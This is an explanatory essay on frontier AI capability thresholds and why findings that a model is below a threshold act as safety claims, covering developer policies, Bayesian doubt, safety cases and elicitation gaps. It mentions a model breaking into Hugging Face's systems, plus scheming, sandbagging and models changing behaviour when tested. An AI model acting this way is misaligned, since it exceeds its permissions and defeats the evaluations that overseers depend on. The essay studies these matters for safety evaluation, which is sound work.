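# Findings that an AI model is below a capability threshold, as safety arguments that few outsiders review

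## Capability thresholds and the decision that a model has not crossed one

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and the best-known are made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The abilities that make these models useful to a biologist or a security engineer may also help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, so developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Many developers have also published policies on what they will do if the tests find any. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an edition that predates the 2026 revisions described below.

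These policies rest on capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra duties for the developer once a model reaches them. The description usually concerns what people could do with the model in the real world and seldom includes a test score. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given them. Someone at the company has to decide whether a model fits the description. A below-threshold finding is the company's recorded conclusion that it does not.

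### The if-then idea

A duty of this kind is often called an if-then commitment: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. The appeal is partly economic, because protections take money and computing power, and guarding against an ability that a model lacks adds little safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system needs computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the models it covers. Few developers would want to use that much on a model that could do no serious damage. Committing in advance can also push a company's staff to get protections ready in time, which Anthropic counts among the past successes of its policy.

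An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic could therefore release a model with no new safeguards if it concluded that the model was weak enough. For a long time, leading AI companies usually released models on this basis. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. This is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks the ability to cause the harm.

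The consequences of crossing a threshold depend on the policy and the threshold. Most often, the developer must add safeguards, which include measures against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and security controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer may also have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes them as something the company is building towards and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Some crossings also lead to outside review, under rules that differ considerably between companies.

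Crossing a threshold can also cause delay. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. It tightened its safeguards without waiting for certainty. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. Astra was only part of the reason, as one of the company's unreleased models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

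### The three main policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The current version, 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and sets four thresholds. One covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that could help well-funded teams develop new ones. A third covers AI systems with so much access and autonomy inside important institutions that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. The last covers automated research, currently with a focus on AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress in a way that points to further acceleration.

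Anthropic has loosened what its policy requires once a model crosses a threshold. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to meet those recommendations unilaterally. It firmly commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

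Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, the framework requires it to halt further development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company announced in August 2026 that the framework no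 longer fits the systems it is building. The replacement was still in preparation in late September, and in November OpenAI was still using High and Critical to classify new models.

Google DeepMind's equivalent is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), whose main thresholds are called critical capability levels. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need for one of them. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. The April revision added lower "tracked" levels in some areas, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations to measure how close a model is to a critical level. It also sets alert thresholds,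 which are meant to be triggered when a model is still below a critical level but might reach it before the next full assessment. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case for release, while one that reaches only a tracked level needs a lighter assessment of the remaining risk.

### From test to decision

The three companies differ in detail, but a new model goes through much the same stages at each.

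Staff first decide how much testing a model needs. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model it plans to release and any update that could plausibly reach a threshold the company has not yet dealt with. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and repeats the full assessment for later versions only if they have gained enough ability to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A finding about one model can also cover others. If OpenAI has judged a model to be below its High threshold, smaller or modified models derived from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

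Testing may begin during training, on checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model), and continues afterward. OpenAI starts with automated tests that it can run on every covered model. These measure proxies for the dangerous ability, since nobody can test directly whether a novice would succeed in making a weapon. The company decides in advance what score should count as a warning. If more evidence seems necessary, it can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, probing by human experts or work by outside evaluators. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

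Staff then collect the results in a capability report, an internal document that sets out the evidence on a model's dangerous abilities for the people who will decide whether it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic introduced these reports in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted them in April 2025. OpenAI's reports go to its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from several departments.

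The company makes the below-threshold finding at this step. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has three main options: determine that the model has crossed a threshold, determine that it has not, or ask for deep dives. If the automated tests stayed below their warning scores, the group may determine that the model has not crossed and "recommend no further action". OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function". An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the framework's new section on governance thin.

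If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could come about, matches each with protections, gives evidence that those protections work and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether this is enough. After a below-threshold finding, there is no second document or decision, and the model can be released under the company's existing safeguards. Google DeepMind explains the reasoning in its rule for accepting risk, under which a model that has reached none of the levels poses an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harm. The finding therefore serves as the argument that the model is safe to release, as a safety case would if the model had crossed a threshold.

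Outsiders mostly learn of the decision from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate parts on each tracked category and on safeguards. Google's equivalent can have a different name, as with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which describes the threat in each area of risk, then gives the test results and a conclusion.

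Anthropic also publishes system cards, and in February 2026 it added Risk Reports, which assess catastrophic risk across its models every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released to the public and some that it uses only internally. In it, the company must discuss whether it believes it has crossed any of its thresholds. For a model that comes out between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis only if Anthropic itself judges the model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

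### What hangs on the answer

Findings that a model is below a threshold can differ greatly in their consequences, as OpenAI's release of 17 November 2026 shows. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. For AI self-improvement, it rated Astra High and Sol below High. The finding about Sol probably changed little, since a High rating in self-improvement requires only strict security controls, which Sol's biology rating already required. The finding that Astra was below Critical for self-improvement made no headline but mattered far more, because a Critical rating would have required OpenAI, under its own framework, to halt further development until it had specified adequate protections.

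OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to remarks by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki that Constantin reported. Pachocki was not necessarily describing a formal threshold decision, but a mistaken finding that a model is below a threshold would have a similar effect, leaving the model without a safeguard it needed.

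The Safety Advisory Group could ask for more tests before deciding, but a reader of the GPT-6.2 system card gets only the verdict and whatever evidence the company chose to publish. What would that reader need to know to believe that the model is below the threshold?

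## What a below-threshold finding claims and what it must show

To believe that a model is below a threshold, a reader has to accept an argument that companies seldom set out in full. It has five premises:

1. The threshold describes the ability that matters for the harm.
2. The tests cover that ability.
3. Elicitation was strong enough to bring out what the model can do.
4. The result will hold until the next assessment.
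5. The people who weighed the evidence did so fairly.

The conclusion is that the company's existing safeguards suffice for that kind of harm.

Most of these premises have a precedent in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), which lists what evaluators assume when they treat a model's poor test results as a sign that it is safe to deploy. They assume that they have thought of every relevant route to harm, that their test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and that they have elicited the model's full ability. When they also make predictions about later models, they assume that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act. The paper calls for regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications.

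The conclusion needs all five premises. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be 59%. If any premise is false, the finding no longer gives much reason to think that the model is below the threshold. The model could still be below it, as a very weak model would be however badly the company tested.

### How each premise can fail

A finding can be correct and the model still dangerous if the threshold describes the wrong ability. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The case assumed that a scheming model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation. An outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability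 Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), offers two examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after bad code sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, though this loss is below the $1 billion the review uses to define severe harm. A model with privileged access might also do great damage without stealth, and a test of stealth would not reveal that risk.

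Tests can also miss the ability that the threshold describes. Failure on a proxy test is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the ability being tested, and there may be another way to do the task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, gives the example of a model that is poor at thinking up new biological threats but helps an attacker in some way that nobody tested. Tests of a model by itself can also fall short, because people may be able to do more with it than it can do alone. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that inexperienced programmers might create malware with a model that could not create it by itself.

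If elicitation was weak, the company tested the right ability but underestimated it. The resulting low score looks the same as one that reflects a real limit.

A finding can also be correct when it is made and wrong months later, even if nobody has retrained the model. Users may find better prompts or connect the model to better tools. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) adds that a model might make use of other models released after it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers leave a buffer for such improvements or treat their results as valid only for a limited time. According to its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests would not reach the critical level either. Barrett and colleagues objected that developers are trying to give their models some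 of the abilities being tested, because a model is more useful when it is aware of its situation. They wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

The fairness premise concerns the company's staff, and all the other premises depend on it because each involves judgements that an outsider usually cannot repeat. Employees of a company that wants to release the model choose the tasks, decide when elicitation has gone far enough and interpret borderline scores. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) identify the risk that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly. Such bias need not be deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the staff who assess models from those who develop them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*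 (2026) recommends independent assessment where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested or an institution's incentives threaten credible review. Decisions about catastrophic risk usually meet all three conditions.

### Proving an ability and disproving it

Developers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability once. Showing that it lacks the ability is much harder, partly because lacking it means that no prompt, tool, number of attempts or additional training would bring it out, and testers can try only some of these.

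Harding and Sharadin define a capability as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried". A failed test might mean that the model tried and could not do the task, but it might also mean that the prompt was confusing, that the model lacked a tool it needed, or that it did not try in the relevant sense.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats test results as a lower bound on ability. In its main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type in a cybersecurity test. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because better techniques may reveal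 more ability later.

The asymmetry has limits, however, because a success proves only the ability that the test measured. If a model answers difficult questions about viruses, the company still has to judge how much the model would help a novice make a weapon. A single success could also be luck, and the definition requires reliability. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold is therefore usually an inference too.

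Failures can also be good evidence if the claim is narrow enough. For misuse, the company only needs to show that realistic attackers could not get dangerous help from the model during the period in question. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could show this in principle, provided they were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators have some advantages, since they can test a version without safety training and can train the model further on dangerous tasks. They lose those advantages if attackers steal the model's weights or the developer publishes them. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations would miss important routes to harm or fail to elicit some ability. They were even more pessimistic about models that might cause harm on their own, because such a model might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

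Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much evidence a run of clean results provides. Suppose a model with elevated risk would give a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100, and an acceptable model to 1 in 200. If a model answers 520 prompts without giving a harmful answer, the odds that it is the riskier kind fall by a factor of about 14, which is substantial evidence. If harmful answers are ten times rarer for both kinds of model, the same result reduces the odds by less than a quarter.

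Kaur also found that when harmful answers are common, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. This does not overturn the asymmetry, because at a rate of 1 in 100 the riskier model should give about five harmful answers in 520. As Kaur acknowledges, seeing only one would therefore suggest that the model is the safer kind. These calculations also concern how often a model does something harmful. On whether it can do so at all, Kaur reaches the usual conclusion that one reproducible success can be strong evidence, while a series of failures is hardly any evidence when successes are rare.

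### How much doubt a negative result leaves

Even good tests leave some chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives its size. The calculation needs three numbers:

- The prior is the chance, before testing, that the model has crossed the threshold.
- Sensitivity is the share of models above the threshold that the tests correctly flag.
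- Specificity is the share of models below the threshold that the tests correctly clear.

Suppose the prior is 10%, the sensitivity 60% and the specificity 95%. Of 1,000 models in this position, 100 have crossed the threshold, and the tests flag 60 of them and miss 40. The tests clear 855 of the other 900 and wrongly flag 45. So 895 models get a negative result, and 40 of those have crossed. The chance that a model with a negative result has crossed, known as the posterior, is 40 out of 895, or about 4.5%.

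The same calculation with other numbers gives quite different results:

| Prior | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance of a crossing after a negative result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 60% | 95% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 95% | 95% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 60% | 95% | 22% |
| 40% | 95% | 95% | 3.4% |

All these numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A negative result multiplies the odds of a crossing by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. This factor is 0.42 when sensitivity is 60% and about 0.05 when it is 95%. Specificity has little effect on a negative result. If it were 80% in the first row, the remaining chance of a crossing would rise only from 4.5% to 5.3%. Poor specificity mostly causes false alarms, which take up the company's time and money.

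The prior matters as much as the tests. Developers keep making their models more capable, so the prior for each new model tends to rise until one crosses the threshold. If a company runs the same tests on each generation, the same clean result therefore gives less reassurance each time. The 22% in the third row is what remains after a clean result from tests of modest sensitivity on a model that was already likely to be close to the threshold.

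More tests help if they have different weaknesses. A second negative result from an independent, equally good set of tests would reduce the 4.5% to about 1.9%. If both sets relied on the same weak elicitation, the second might add nothing. Barrett and colleagues found this problem in Google DeepMind's stealth tests, which were less independent than one would expect from their number.

In practice, nobody knows the real sensitivity. To measure it directly, testers would need models already known to be above the threshold, and for a new dangerous ability there may be none. Testers can only estimate it from how well the tests cover the threshold and how good the elicitation was. Barrett and colleagues considered giving numerical likelihoods for Google DeepMind's evidence but decided against publishing point estimates, partly because the numbers would have been highly subjective.

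A model might also cross a threshold without anyone using it to do serious harm, so the remaining chance of a crossing differs from the chance of a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over the period of a system's deployment. If all the danger came from undetected crossings, a 4.5% chance of a crossing would meet that standard only if fewer than about 2% of such crossings led to catastrophe. For a 22% chance, the figure would be about 0.5%. A company that relies on a negative result therefore also relies on a view of what would happen if the result were wrong.

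### Four statements that are easy to confuse

*Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends that readers of any claim about an AI system ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. These questions help when reading system cards, in which four quite different statements can sound alike.

"The tests did not show a crossing" is a report of the test results. It can be true of a model far above the threshold if the tests were bad enough.

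"We believe it has not crossed" is a judgement about the model. The company has to think the tests were informative, but it doesn't have to be very certain. It could honestly say this with a 22% chance of being wrong.

"We have ruled out a crossing" is a much stronger claim. It means the company considers the remaining chance too small to matter, so the company needs a standard for how small is small enough. The 0.6% in the second row of the table might be low enough for a moderate harm but too high for a catastrophic one.

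"We cannot rule it out" means that the chance the model has crossed the threshold is too large to dismiss, not that the model has probably crossed it. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the "yellow zone", the middle of its three risk levels, for biological and chemical risks. It added that any further claim would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment.

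If there is a 4.5% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, a company could truthfully make three of these statements at once: its tests did not show a crossing, it believes there was none, and it cannot rule one out. If its policy requires new safeguards only when the model has probably crossed, the company can release the model without them, but if the policy requires them unless the company can rule a crossing out, the same evidence means that it must add them. OpenAI took the cautious approach with Astra in August 2026.

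The gap between the first two statements can be wide. Barrett and colleagues judged that Google DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to a narrow claim, that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks the company had designed. They judged that the tests gave only weak support to the broad claim that the model lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. The results for the model's awareness of its situation followed the same pattern. This difference is lost when a summary includes only the statement that the model "lacks" an ability, and a company's release decision usually depends on the broad claim.

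### Inability arguments as safety cases

Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds, using the analogy of a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is a baby. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal the diamond but doesn't. In a deference argument, the head of the security service, who represents a credible AI adviser, assures others that the diamond is safe.

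Their inability argument starts with a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The team identifies ways that people or the system itself could cause a catastrophe if there were no restrictions, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. It then designs proxy tasks that a system would have to be able to do to carry out any of those plans. The developer trains the system on the tasks, ideally with human demonstrations, and shows that it still fails. The argument also requires that this training reliably elicits ability, that the system will remain unable to do the tasks throughout its deployment, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm.

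Clymer and colleagues thought an inability argument could be strong if the developer showed a margin of safety, meaning that the system also fails at much easier versions of the dangerous task. They regarded GPT-2, a model from 2019, as unlikely to cause a catastrophe for this reason. They also expected inability arguments to stop working as AI improved, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. OpenAI's November 2026 ratings fit that expectation. The company can no longer argue that GPT-6.2 Astra is too weak to be dangerous in cybersecurity, although it still relies on the model being below Critical for AI self-improvement.

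Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, wrote a more detailed template for cybersecurity. Its top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It supports that claim in three steps and lists at each step "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail.

| Step | What the developer does | Example of a defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
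| From objective to risk models | Identifies combinations of attacker, method and target | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| From risk models to proxy tasks | Chooses measurable tasks, and scores that would count as dangerous | Evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks that the system does badly |
| From proxy tasks to evaluation | Tests the system and shows that elicitation was adequate | Hostile states may have better data for training the system than the evaluators do |

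In the worked example, the attacker has no technical expertise and wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the AI system would not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". It tests the AI system on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice computer system to find a hidden string of text. To learn which score matches apprentice level, the developer also needs to test people of different skill levels, who may be less motivated in a study than in a real attack. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, reasoning that an AI system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

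Parts of the template go beyond showing inability. A developer cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so for these Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the system offline quickly. Some of the template's claims have no evidence behind them, including the claim that poor technique and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) are the only important reasons elicitation might fall short. The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities instead, which would bring it closer to the Bayesian calculation above.

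Later work has been less confident in inability arguments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) presents a safety case that builds on Google DeepMind's argument about scheming but relies much more on control measures and other safeguards. Many of the defeaters it lists would defeat an inability argument that stood alone. For example, if a model recognised that it was being tested and changed its behaviour, that would seriously weaken the inability part of the case but leave the control parts unaffected. The paper finds strong reasons to remove the inability part altogether.

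Inability can also be confused with refusal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) puts the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm in the same category as training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, but the two need different evidence. A model that refuses may still be able to help, and someone who gets around the refusal, or removes it by further training, can use that ability. Clymer and colleagues would count reliable refusal as a form of trustworthiness.

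### Is the finding only a sorting step?

A company could reply that these requirements are too demanding for a below-threshold finding. On this view, the finding only separates models that need special attention from those that don't, much as a nurse in an emergency department decides who should see a doctor first. The company isn't claiming that the model is safe, and it will make the full argument later for the models that need one. If every model needed a safety case, staff would spend months proving the safety of models that nobody seriously suspects of being dangerous.

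The objection is right about effort, and the Frontier Model Forum describes a sensible way to save it. A developer compares a clearly weaker model with an earlier one and reserves expensive studies for models near a threshold. The developer can also allow for doubt by sending more models than necessary for further testing, since missing a danger is worse than running an unnecessary test.

A below-threshold finding is a safety claim if the developer relies on it when releasing the model. After such a finding, there may be no safeguard against that particular harm, and the main reason to expect no catastrophe is that the model is too weak to help cause one. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this when it writes that these assessments can establish that risk is "sufficiently low" before any safeguards. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on inability arguments,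 explicit or implicit, to assure safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a safety case for a system of the time, and the evidence was a set of below-threshold findings showing that the system had not crossed a series of capability "red lines".

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal to one of the main machine-learning conferences, uses a broad definition of a safety claim that would also cover these findings. The definition includes published claims about whether a model increases someone's dangerous abilities, whether evaluations were sufficient and whether a release is justified. A system card that reports a below-threshold finding may make all three kinds of claim.

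Some below-threshold findings only classify a model. If OpenAI was wrong that GPT-6.2 Sol was below the threshold for AI self-improvement, the security controls required by the model's biology rating would still be in place. The finding that Astra was below Critical in the same category had no such backup. One can tell the two kinds of finding apart by supposing that a finding is wrong and asking what protection would remain.

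A finding may also support more releases than the one it was written for. The Frontier Model Forum says a developer can show that a new model is acceptable by showing it is less capable than an earlier model the developer considered safe without safeguards. If the developer was wrong about the earlier model, the new one may be dangerous too, even if the comparison is correct.

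## Elicitation: whether the tests drew out what the model can do

In September 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about the obscure, hands-on knowledge that makes biological weapons hard to produce. The model scored 63%, against a company warning score of 80%. But Astra had declined to answer many questions fully, because OpenAI trains its models to avoid such topics. When the company counted those responses as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both figures, and anyone who saw only the first would have thought the model was below the warning score.

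Astra's actual knowledge probably lies between the two. The difference between that and the 63% is an elicitation gap, meaning the difference between what a test showed and what the model could do with better elicitation. Mistakes in elicitation can hide an ability but hardly ever create one, so weak elicitation favours a finding that the model is below the threshold.

When the risk is misuse, testers only have to draw out as much capability as realistic attackers could. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses elicitation experiments partly to imitate attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

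### Prompts, tools, refusals and further training

Prompting is the elicitation method that takes the fewest resources. Testers can ask the model to split a task into parts, or to reason in writing before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). A model may fail because of how a prompt is worded, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests asking the same thing in several ways. Faults in the test can also make a model seem less capable than it is. When METR (2026) ran models on long software tasks, the scoring code at first rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

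With tools such as a command line or a Python interpreter, a model can run the code it has written, read any error message and try again. The software around the model, called a scaffold, passes the results back and keeps the model working on the task. It may also summarise earlier work to keep a long task within the amount of text the model can handle at once. Some scaffolds have several copies of a model work together or criticise each other. Without tools or a scaffold, the model has to get everything right from memory, and its score understates what a user with ordinary software could achieve.

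OpenAI's experts gave Astra a generous set-up for its hacking tests, with web access, debugging tools and up to 64 helper agents, then left it to attack a widely used browser without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The targets and set-ups both differed, so elicitation may not explain the gap in results. Still, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity depends on attacks against hardened targets, and a company with only Irregular's result could have reached a different conclusion.

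Refusals are a particular problem in biology. One remedy is to adjust the score. OpenAI counts every refusal as a success, which gives an upper limit. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra's biological abilities, leaves out refused questions, which gives a fair estimate only if the model would have done equally well on them. The other remedy is to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, often called "helpful-only". OpenAI did this on three new biology tests linked to its Critical threshold. The helpful-only version did slightly better than the ordinary one on two tests and slightly worse on the third, and neither reached the warning score on any of them. Refusals therefore do not explain the low results on these three tests.

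Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, is the most demanding method. It can bring out knowledge that prompts miss, and anyone who steals the model's weights can use it. Its results are harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model something new. If testers leave it out, their finding applies only to people who can't train the model themselves.

### Repeated attempts

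Few attackers stop after one failure. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that solves a task on 5% of attempts therefore has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. A report that gives only the 5% figure makes this model look almost incapable, although a user willing to try 20 times would probably get what they wanted.

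More attempts help less if the failures have a common cause. An average of 5% over 100 tasks might mean that the model always solves five of them and never solves the other 95, in which case repetition would change nothing. To benefit from more attempts, the user also has to recognise a success. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in worked, but someone with 20 candidate laboratory procedures may have to carry out each one to learn which is right.

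A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to succeed some of the time. If it fails all 30 attempts at a dangerous task, the highest success rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, which is about 9.5%. The true rate may well be zero, but the test has not ruled out 9.5%, and at that rate a user with 20 attempts would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit, so testers would need about 300 failures in a row to bring it down to 1%.

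### Computing budgets

Most recent work on elicitation gaps concerns how much computing power a model can use while it works on a task. Evaluators usually limit this in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. For a long time the limit seldom mattered in hacking tests, because models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reported that this had changed with models released since November 2025. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million tokens per attempt to its maximum of 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Irregular ran a similar experiment on its own tasks and found gains at large budgets.

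Many attackers could afford an attempt under the 50-million-token limit, which cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators pay far more in total because they have to run many tasks several times each, while an attacker may need only one success. AISI gives the example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold.

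In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pattern extends beyond hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks. Every model used the same simple scaffold, had a much larger budget than usual and could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gain from raising the usual budget to the larger one.

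| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
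| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on the first two tests varied widely between models. The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's earlier results on hacking exercises, but all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so even those results are lower bounds.

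Letting models submit more answers raised scores on all five tests, by between 6 and 17 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9 points without that feedback. A company that allows one answer and gives no feedback in its tests may therefore underestimate what a model could do for a hacker, who can see from the target whether an attempt worked. But these gains somewhat overstate the models' ability, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests.

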